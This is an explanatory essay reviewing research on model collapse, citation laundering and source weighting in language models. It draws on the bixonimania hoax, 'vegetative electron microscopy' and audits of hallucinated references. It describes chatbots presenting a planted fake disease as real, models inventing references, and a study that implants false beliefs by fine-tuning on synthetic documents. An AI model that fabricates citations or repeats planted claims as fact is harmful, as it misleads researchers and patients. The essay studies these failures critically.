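The higher rates of outdated answers are clear evidence that copying preserves facts after they stop being true. The lowest rates are weak evidence, because even the lineage with only fresh text gave an old address up to 3 percent of the time, presumably by chance.

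Le then estimated φ and σ from the restart lineages in which nobody moved, and used the formula to predict the others. For the 1,800 less famous people, the predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The restart models got only around one in ten of these people right even when nobody moved, so the small error is not strong evidence for the formula. For the 200 best-known people, some predictions were off by as much as 70 points. Accuracy on these people had barely fallen when nobody moved, so Le couldn't tell from that data how much of it came from fresh text and how much from copying. The formula also described the inherit lineages poorly, because it has no term for knowledge that stays in the weights.

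### Why inherited weights help and then mislead

A restart model must relearn every address from its current training text, while an inherit model can keep an address from an earlier batch even if the new batch leaves that person out. In a fixed world, each batch adds to what the inherit model has already learned, which is how the inherit lineage reached 65 percent and overtook the lineage trained only on fresh text.

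When a person moves, the weights keep the old address until newer text replaces it, which may take several generations if the fresh text rarely mentions that person. With 30 percent fresh text, the inherit lineage's accuracy fell about four times as fast as the restart lineage's as the rate of moving rose. The inherit lineage was still more accurate at every rate tested, but it gave more outdated answers. Similarly, a new version of model B that continues from its old weights is more likely to retain the date 14 May, but also more likely to keep answering that the bridge is closed.

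Inherited weights don't always help in a fixed world either. Le trained OPT-125m on abstracts of computational linguistics papers written after its pretraining. The inherit lineages became worse than the restart lineages at predicting rare words, and were still getting worse when the experiment ended, probably because repeated training erodes useful knowledge in the original weights. This couldn't happen in the experiment with 2,000 invented people, because the original weights contained nothing about them.

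### Who keeps paying to find things out

Fresh text depends on people finding things out, and people who can ask a model may stop doing so. Le models this with an idea from anthropology. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), Rogers imagined animals called snerdwumps that live in a changing environment. Some work out for themselves how best to behave, which takes time or involves risk. Others avoid the time and risk by copying a random member of the previous generation.

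While copiers are rare, they do better than animals that check the environment themselves, because they mostly copy animals that have just checked. As copying spreads, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than animals that check for themselves. The population is then no better off than if no animal had been able to copy, a result now called Rogers' paradox.

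Le replaces the snerdwumps with people who can either find out a fact or ask a model. A correct answer is worth 1. Finding out the fact subtracts c from that, leaving 1 − c. Asking subtracts nothing, so it is worth a on average, where a is the model's accuracy. People switch to whichever option is worth more, and the next model trains on what they write. The share of people choosing each option stops changing only when a equals 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the model ends up 70 percent accurate, and people are on average no better off than before it existed.

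If copying is perfect, the share of training text that must come from people who found things out is

u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

Rogers' equations give the same formula when copying takes no effort. With c at 0.3 and 5 percent of facts changing per generation, about 12 percent of the training text has to come from people who find things out themselves. That requires about 18 percent of people to keep doing so if models write 30 percent of the text, and about 31 percent if models write 60 percent. If copying loses facts, some people have to keep finding things out even in a world where facts never change, and with σ at 0.9 the required share of text is about 19 percent.

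The people who keep checking facts for themselves are those who can do so most easily, like the woman beside the bridge, who only has to look out of her window. Le shows that when the effort of checking differs between people, the others gain from the model. In one example, where effort ranged evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without a model to 0.84 with one. Effort obviously differs in practice, so the claim that nobody benefits is too pessimistic. The more robust conclusion is that the model's accuracy depends on how many people still find it worthwhile to check for themselves.

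Checking answers can improve accuracy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates people who can learn for themselves or from an AI that tracks the population's average knowledge. The population's accuracy rose when people could reject a wrong answer and investigate for themselves, but not when the AI was withheld whenever it was likely to be less reliable than finding out for themselves. In Le's version, with a penalty of 0.05 for checking and 0.3 for finding out, the model settles at about 93 percent accuracy instead of 70. But both studies assume that a check reliably exposes a wrong answer. For the bridge, checking might mean ringing the council, which takes as much effort as finding out.

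Neither study observed real people. The most doubtful assumption in Le's model is that people respond to how often the language model is actually right. People who can't recognise a wrong answer might keep asking the language model questions after its accuracy has fallen well below 70 percent.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's facts deteriorate before its language does. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, on Wikipedia text that was 25, 50 or 100 percent synthetic. They then tested it on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

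The paper describes three stages. The model first keeps its facts, then gives well-formed but wrong answers, and finally becomes incoherent. The lineages with 25 and 50 percent synthetic text reached the second stage, and the fully synthetic one reached the third. One question asked what a passage about Hernando Cortés showed about Spanish aims in America. In the 50 percent lineage, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 99.9 percent. By generation 4, the model gave "escaping oppression at home" a probability of 93 percent.

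This evidence is weaker than the paper's confident language suggests. The same table of examples lists a wrong answer from the original model for the fully synthetic lineage, although all three lineages supposedly started from the same model. The paper also reports no lineage trained only on human text, so some of the damage may have come from repeatedly fine-tuning a chat model on fragments of Wikipedia. Measured coherence declined gradually in every lineage, so fluency suffered too.

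Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, cite this study and write that surface fluency is "the last thing to go", but they add no evidence for it. In a small fine-tuning test, they found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, though they didn't train a series of models.

*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) included the missing control: lineages in which every generation trained on the original human-written data. In the recursive lineages, each later model trained on its predecessor's answers. Bhandari and Lingthep fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights to answer research questions using a supplied passage. Each lineage had four generations, and the test set was always the same 1,000 questions.

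In the recursive lineage, the share of disease and chemical names in the 3-billion-weight model's answers that also appeared in the passage fell by 24 percentage points, while in the control it rose by 9. For the smaller model, it fell by 16 points and rose by 5. The larger model's answers also grew from an average of 42 words to 60 in the recursive lineage, but shrank from 43 to 38 in the control. A reader might think the longer answers were more thorough, even though the passage supported less of their content.

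The control makes it more likely that synthetic text caused the change. But the study measures accuracy only indirectly, because a name that isn't in the passage may still be correct, and the software counted synonyms as mismatches. No expert judged whether the answers were medically correct, and the team ran each version only twice.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on their own output for ten generations to see which parts of language disappear first. With Llama 2, the rarest quarter of English sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns.

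One construction that depends on context is "It was on 14 May that the bridge closed", which a writer might use to correct someone who thought it was the 15th. The models also got worse at rare irregular verbs. They had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by generation 3 but still mostly used "went" at generation 10. Guo and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy. But if ordinary grammar lasts longest, readers who judge a text by its grammar will be slow to notice other losses.

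Skills may follow a similar pattern. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that synthetic data can strengthen what a model already does well while weakening skills that its training supports poorly.

Clear text is a poor reason to trust an answer, because fluency supports an answer only if right answers tend to be more fluent than wrong ones. In Le's invented world, a current address and an old one fit into the same sentence, so the wording can't help the reader choose between them. Garbled text is still a good reason to doubt an answer.

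A reader can better judge a model's answer by considering how often people write about the fact and how often facts of that kind change. The date a bridge closed will never change, so the main danger is that a model has lost it and makes one up. An answer about whether the bridge is open now is riskier, because it may also be out of date.

### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments had between 125 million and 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. Some of the reasoning applies at any size, though, because no model can learn an address from text that leaves it out, and an accurate copy of an old address doesn't show that the person has since moved.

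The percentages may differ for larger models. OPT-125m learned only about 55 percent of the addresses even when all its text was fresh. A larger model would probably need fewer mentions to learn each address, which would raise both φ and σ. It would then lose fewer facts but could keep outdated ones for longer.

There is little evidence on whether a model's size itself lessens or worsens collapse. In the biomedical study, the 3-billion-weight model deteriorated more than the smaller one on most measures, but Bhandari and Lingthep rightly don't draw a general rule from two sizes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets amplified collapse.

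Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, continued a model's pretraining on new text instead of only fine-tuning it, which is closer to what developers do. Accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when the synthetic share was high, and realistic selection of the synthetic text only partly reduced the damage. The losses are therefore harder to dismiss as a side effect of fine-tuning tiny models, though they should be smaller for developers who keep plenty of human text in the mixture.

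Le predicts that as synthetic text accumulates, models will become unreliable first on subjects where facts change quickly. Researchers could test this on large models by turning off web search, asking successive releases about facts that changed on known dates, and counting how often each release gives the old answer.

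## How claims without support acquired sources

A lineage can lose facts, keep outdated ones, and pick up claims that nobody ever had grounds for. Such claims are harder to spot once they have a source. In **citation laundering**, an unsupported claim comes to look supported because respectable sources repeat or cite it. In **circular sourcing**, sources appear to confirm a claim but all trace back to one source, sometimes the claim itself.

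Suppose model A had invented the bridge's reopening date, 4 June, in its summary. A newspaper copies the date from the website, and the website's owner later adds a link to the newspaper. Anyone who follows the link finds the same date there, although nobody has checked it with the council. People were creating loops like this long before language models existed.

### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up. The name spread to hundreds of websites, to the Independent and the Daily Mail, and to a book published by the University of Chicago. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 story in the Telegraph as evidence for the name. Eric Randall told the story in the New Yorker that year, in *How a Raccoon Became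 an Aardvark*.

The edit, the newspaper stories and the reference are all documented. We can only infer that the journalists got the name from Wikipedia, directly or through another website, but the inference is strong because Randall found no use of the name online before the edit, and two people are unlikely to think of it separately. A false date such as "4 June" would have been much harder to trace, because a journalist could have got it anywhere. Much of the best evidence about how unsupported claims spread therefore comes from odd names and phrases.

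The web cartoonist Randall Munroe called this kind of loop "citogenesis" in 2011. If the claim is about what something is called, the loop can make it true. For example, if enough people call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, that becomes one of their names. Repeating a wrong date for a bridge's reopening in newspapers does not make it correct.

### Greenberg's map of a belief

Researchers can produce a similar effect without a hoax. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* in the BMJ, a medical journal. He studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. According to this belief, patients' muscles produce β-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and the protein damages them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the belief and mapped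 675 citations between them.

He counted 220,553 citation paths that supported the belief. A path is a chain of references from one paper to another, and the number of paths grows very quickly. If a review cites three papers, each of those cites three others, and all nine cite the same experiment, there are nine paths from the review to that experiment. Copies of a report add no evidence for it, so the 220,553 paths measure how well supported the belief looked.

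Greenberg found that authors mostly ignored contrary evidence. Of the citations to the main experiments, 94 percent went to papers whose data supported the belief and 6 percent to papers whose data weakened it. The favourable citations then multiplied through papers that had no data of their own on the question. Some authors also cited papers that had only suggested a hypothesis as if they had shown it to be true. Greenberg obtained grant applications under freedom of information law and found the same habits in them, sometimes used to justify the request for money.

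He showed that the belief had a stronger reputation than the experiments justified, not that it was false. Every paper in his network existed. The problem was in what the papers said, so a reader who checked only whether the references were real would have missed it.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of invalid references, cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without consulting the originals. This copying can spread errors, and references that a language model made up, from one reference list to many others.

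### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A Russian chemist found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory method. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on problems in published research, the chemist posted a comment about the phrase in November 2022 under the pseudonym *Paralabrax clathratus*. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer and fellow investigator, searched for the phrase and found it in several more papers.

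Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, 2025) then tested which language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving each model snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently supplied the phrase. Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. With a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next one. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still produced it.

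The table sets out the whole chain as Snoswell and colleagues reconstruct it.

| Link | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Digitised articles from the 1950s join "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next | The garbled text reached web pages that developers train on |
| Translation | Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 use the phrase in English captions and abstracts | Someone confused the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative", which differ by one dot |
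| Into a model | GPT-3 completes snippets with the phrase, and GPT-2 and BERT don't | GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl |
| Into more papers | The phrase appears more often in the 2020s, and in 22 papers by April 2025 | Models supplied it to some of the authors |
| Into later models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produce it | The error may now be permanent |

Common Crawl is a reasonable guess, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it and the developers of GPT-2 and BERT used other collections. But GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorize a larger number of rare phrases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of size. Completing a snippet of an old paper shows that a model has learned the phrase, but not how often the model would use it in a new paper.

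The step from models to papers is the weakest. Retraction Watch notes that most of the papers had authors from Iran, which a slip between two Farsi words would explain far better than a chatbot used worldwide. Some of the papers may also have copied from one another. The ibuprofen paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered places on its author list. This suggests a paper mill, a business that produces papers and sells authorship of them. Models may have added to the total, especially if authors used them to translate or reword text. But neither account identifies any paper whose authors got the phrase from a model.

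The tests also don't show that one model learned the phrase from another's output. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could have learned it from the same scans and Iranian papers as GPT-3.

Publishers did more than any model to make the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seem legitimate. In February 2024, the journal *Industrial Crops and Products* published a paper whose authors claimed to have used it to study cellulose that bacteria made from date syrup. When Retraction Watch asked about the phrase, a spokesperson for Elsevier, the journal's publisher, said the editor-in-chief accepted it as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov pointed out that bacterial cellulose isn't a vegetative structure.

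Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction. Until then, a reader who doubted the phrase could have found it in a peer-reviewed journal whose publisher said it was meaningful.

Other publishers handled it differently. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, partly because of "nonstandard phrases" and compromised peer review. MDPI corrected another paper to say "scanning electron microscopy". Developers can't correct a model as easily. They could remove every page with the phrase from the training data, but that would also remove the articles that explain why it's nonsense.

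### Bixonimania

With the microscope, investigators had to work backwards from the papers. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, started from the other end. She wanted to show her students where the text behind language models comes from, so she and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens discolours the eyelids, and watched where it went. The main dates are:

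- **16 March 2024:** a post on the blogging site Medium asks how many people suffer from bixonimania.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real.
- **26 April and 6 May 2024:** the team posts two fake studies on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been through peer review.
- **27 November 2024:** the medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second fake study.
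- **30 March 2026:** *Cureus* retracts that paper.
- **7 April 2026:** *Nature* publishes Chris Stokel-Walker's feature *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.
- **10 April 2026:** the server withdraws the second fake study.

The team made the studies easy to recognise as fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), has a lead author whose name roughly means "lying loser". It describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". The participants have skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red.

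Three of the titles in its reference list mention bixonimania, and two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team began to circulate the name. These papers were invented, like the disease, but a reader who only skimmed the list would have thought that several groups were already studying it.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers that *Nature* collected. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

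Asking a chatbot about bixonimania by name is a poor test of its judgment, because nothing else on the web competed with the planted pages. The chatbots did less badly when given only symptoms, which is a better test. In Scientific American's podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

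### Whether the chatbots searched or remembered

Retrieval explains chatbots' first answers about bixonimania, in April 2024, much better than training does. Osmanovic Thunström mainly credits Common Crawl, and so training, but the dates make that very unlikely for these answers. To get bixonimania into a model's weights by then, a developer would have had to collect a blog post from the middle of March, train on it and release the result within about six weeks. A chatbot with web search could have found the post as soon as a search engine listed it, and Copilot was built around Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

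The fake studies can't explain many of those answers either, because the first went up on 26 April and the second in May. Chatbots that answered earlier in April were probably relying on a blog.

Models released in 2025 might well have trained on the fake studies, but chatbots could also still find them online. It's hard to tell from outside which route led to a later answer because, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains, chatbots don't search for every question and companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to. Asking a model the same questions with web search switched off would settle which it was. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe such a comparison in the interview, though she mentions that current systems also take in live information.

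How long a chatbot continues to present bixonimania as a real disease depends partly on whether it searches before answering. After the *Nature* feature, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. This is easy for a system that searches, because a search for bixonimania now brings up articles about the hoax. A model that learned about the disease in training and answers without searching will continue to present it as real at least until its developer changes the weights.

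### The paper that cited it

In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 people with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in northern India. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cite the second fake study.

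The rest of the paper is unrelated to the hoax, but the sentence fits in well with it. Banchhor and colleagues found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for patients with mild ones. A study that blamed blue light seemed to explain this result, and people are less likely to check a source that agrees with them.

Anyone can see the sentence and the reference, but it is an inference that the three doctors had not read the fake study. Its methods section mentions "made-up individuals", which nobody who read that far could have missed. The doctors may have read the abstract, which doesn't contain that phrase and looks respectable apart from the skin types. It is not known how they found the study. A chatbot may have suggested it, but they could also have found it through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles.

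Osmanovic Thunström also says that the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. If she's right, the claim went from planted text to a journal and back to chatbots. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024. The journal retracted the paper after 16 months.

### When the link leads to another model

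People wrote the bixonimania pages as a trick, but a chatbot that searches may also find model-written text that was not meant as a hoax. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by its model Grok. In January 2026 The Verge reported figures from Ahrefs, a company that studies search results. Ahrefs had given ChatGPT 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia among the sources for about 263,000 of the answers, or 2 percent. English Wikipedia was a source for about 2.9 million, or 21 percent. Gemini cited Grokipedia much less often, in about 8,600 of 9.5 million answers.

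These percentages depend on the prompts that Ahrefs chose, which may differ from what people ask. Still, 2 percent is a lot for an encyclopedia that was three months old. A user who follows the link to check the chatbot is only comparing one model's output with another's. She would still have to check whether the article's own references, if it has any for that claim, support it.

### References to works that don't exist

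A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Language models produce them because references follow a rigid pattern, and a model can fill it with authors, a title and a journal that often occur in the same field. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. The invented share ranged from 14 percent for the best model to 95 percent for the worst. Those models were answering on their own, and the effect on the published record depends on how many invented references authors leave in their papers.

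Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), hold mostly preprints. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and they sampled a tenth of them.

They searched two large databases for each title and found 95.1 percent. They then used a language model to help remove references to websites and other non-academic sources and correct titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

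Some references fail such a search for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure publisher, and did so before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over the rate in the years before ChatGPT. The share of references with no match was steady until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN.

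Those shares are small, but scientists write so many references that the four collections together gained about 12,700 hallucinated ones in August 2025 alone. The estimate of 146,932 for the whole year assumes that the trend continued after the data ended.

The evidence that language models caused the rise is its timing and the higher rate of hallucinated references in fields and individual papers whose wording suggests heavier use of models. This is good evidence about the overall rise, and nobody has offered another explanation that fits as well, but the method doesn't establish that a model invented any particular reference.

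Most of the fake references appear in lists of mostly genuine ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The fake references also tend to name prolific researchers. Where Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed authors to real people, those people had published 69 percent more than authors named in comparable genuine references. A reader who sees a plausible title and a leading name they recognise, listed among genuine references, has little reason to look it up.

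Editors and moderators don't catch many either. An estimated 79 percent of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past moderators, whose job isn't to audit reference lists. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. These references now appear in journals although no one has done anything to support them, which is the simplest form of citation laundering.

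### How a fake reference passes the test

Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if they found a clearly matching record on Google Scholar, or if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title, even without the work itself. This is a sensible way to treat old books and local reports, which may exist only on paper. Before language models, several papers were unlikely to cite the same non-existent work unless one had copied another's mistake.

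The rule makes the estimate most likely to miss the laundered references that spread most widely. Suppose a model invents a title and one author cites it. Google Scholar shows at most one citation, so the method counts the reference as unmatched. If four more authors copy it, Google Scholar shows five papers citing the same title, and the method accepts it. All five references then drop out of the count, although the work still does not exist.

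This is one reason to think 146,932 is too low, and Zhao and colleagues call their estimates a probable lower bound. They also looked separately at references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of these has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. An author who looks up a doubtful reference may find an entry that exists only because earlier authors cited the reference without checking it.

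Xu and colleagues checked references more strictly, but on a smaller scale. They examined 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, just over 1 percent of the papers examined. The rate of invalid references in 2025 was 81 percent higher than the average for the previous five years.

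One invalid reference turned up in 16 papers, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that errors propagate. Copying is the most likely explanation, since 41.5 percent of the 94 researchers they surveyed admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. But several authors could also have independently got the same made-up reference from the same chatbot. And "invalid" in this study covers real works with badly wrong details as well as titles nobody could trace, so the reference may be a garbled version of a real work, a kind of error authors were making long before 2022.

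A third audit, in *The Lancet*, counted papers containing fabricated references rather than the references themselves. The proportion rose about tenfold, from 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. All three audits found an increase, but their rates are hard to compare because each covers different papers and uses its own definition of a fabricated reference.

All three would also miss the distortion that Greenberg studied, in which the cited work exists but doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than invented sources, and nobody has a reliable way to count it.

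### The link that nobody has measured

The loop would be complete if a developer trained a new model on papers that cite a reference an earlier model invented, and the new model gave that reference to someone else. Zhao and colleagues write that tomorrow's models "will learn today's hallucinations", since developers train on the same open collections that the team examined. They support the point with the *Nature* experiment on model collapse. Xu and colleagues say more cautiously that future models may reproduce the inventions. Neither team tested this, and there seems to be no direct evidence from anyone else that a later model has repeated a reference an earlier one made up.

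The prediction is reasonable because GPT-3 learned a meaningless phrase that probably appeared on very few pages, and a larger model would have at least as good a chance of learning a title that 16 papers cite. But a new model might also produce the title without having learned it from any text, because models trained on similar text invent similar things.

To tell the two apart, researchers could take references that models invented on a known date, such as those in Xu and colleagues' collection, and find which of them later appeared in papers. Then they could ask newer models for references on the same subjects, with web search switched off, and see whether the invented references that appeared in papers come up more often than those that didn't. They would have to put the same questions to a model trained before any of the papers came out, because titles that models invent easily will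 reach more authors, and so more papers, and would come up more often even if no model had learned anything from print.

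## Whether models weigh their sources or absorb them

A scientist who finds an invented reference in a paper will usually doubt the rest of it. Reductionists such as Fricker want hearers to assess speakers this way, and anti-reductionists such as Burge want them at least to notice a defeater. A language model could do either by learning less from a bad source during training, or by giving it less influence when answering a question from pages in its context window.

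### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss. For each token, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose four pages in the training text give a date for the bridge closure. Three websites have "15 May" and the council's notice has "14 May". If the model can't tell from the preceding words which page it is on, and it gives "15" a probability of p, its average loss on that token is

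−(3/4) log p − (1/4) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 3/4, so the council's notice has the weight of one page in four. If the preceding words do identify the page, the loss is lowest when the model continues the notice with "14" and the websites with "15". In both cases the objective rewards predicting what each source will print, not working out which source is right.

Reliability can still matter indirectly. The bus timetable and the letter about the detour both fit 14 May, so a model that had learned the date from the council's notice would predict them slightly better. Training might therefore favour learning from pages that help predict other pages.

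### Sources with a record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models weigh their sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers that used them, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings, each representing a source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the second never did.

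The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. This time both sources were right. When the team asked about the new people, the model did better on those the first source had defined. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. The team calls this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The loss didn't explicitly encourage this, since the second stage had no questions to get right.

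This resembles the way a person judges a speaker by their record, and the details partly support that comparison. When a source agreed with the answers only half the time, its label made no difference. When the labels were right 95 percent of the time, the model learned more from the good source's occasional false definitions than from the bad source's occasional true ones.

The effect is fragile, though. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights, and it usually appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had not seen before than from the reliable one, and the team couldn't explain why. All of these results come from artificial data.

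Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess which source had defined an alias from the model's internal activity during a question. The classifier couldn't do this when they used their standard wording, so the model had probably learned more from one source without storing which source each claim came from. Similarly, a person may believe something because she read it in a good newspaper, but forget where she read it. If the newspaper turns out to have been careless that year, she won't know which of her beliefs to drop.

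"Reliable" in this experiment also means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. A website that copies other sites could meet that standard as easily as one that checks facts firsthand.

### Respectable names in the training text

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more natural text. They had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other documents that all supported one false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Afterwards it tended to use the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling it that its training had included something false made only a slight difference.

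The team then rewrote the documents to attribute their content to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Changing the attribution made no difference to how well the model learned the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced this learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Clear statements of the claim and agreement between documents mattered much more.

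This is the closest thing to a realistic test of whether models weigh their sources during training, and the result is discouraging. It isn't decisive, because the documents all took the same side and a famous name may have made little difference. A harder test would train a model on conflicting documents, some from a respected institution and some from an anonymous blog.

The model did resist some claims. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model was thus somewhat sensitive to reasons to doubt a claim, but the experiment found almost no sensitivity to signs that might discredit or support a source.

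### Labels that a model can cite

Developers could make sources easier to learn by attaching labels to documents. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. They gave each document an identifier and trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the labelled text. They then used examples from half of the documents to teach the model to follow an answer with the identifier of its source document.

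They tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence of the training text, the model answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 80.9 percent for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was also right 47.3 percent of the time. Placing the identifier only once, at the end of each document, worked poorly unless the model also learned to reproduce the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier worked better but made the training text about 80 percent longer.

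A model that could do this for the bridge might lead the user back to the newspaper. But the test was easier than real use, because each fact appeared in only one document and the software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model couldn't invent a reference. The model also never had to choose between two documents that disagreed. It learned to name a source, which helps a person who wants to weigh it, but it didn't learn to weigh sources itself.

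Labels can also change how much a model learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which a fixed string at the start of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. "Useful" meant that the subject came up often. To mark accurate documents with the string instead, a developer would first have to find out which ones were accurate.

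### What makes a retrieved page convincing

A model that answers from retrieved pages can weigh its sources more easily, because its input often includes the source's name. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models relied mainly on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

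In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, and the team measured how naming a source changed the probability of each answer. Government agencies generally had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

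That ranking is sensible enough as a first guess, but repetition overturned it. The team set one table from a government agency against a table from social media and varied how the second one appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in points | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table, with two users named above it | 6 | Government |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 | Social media |
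| The same table twice, from one user | 30 | Social media |

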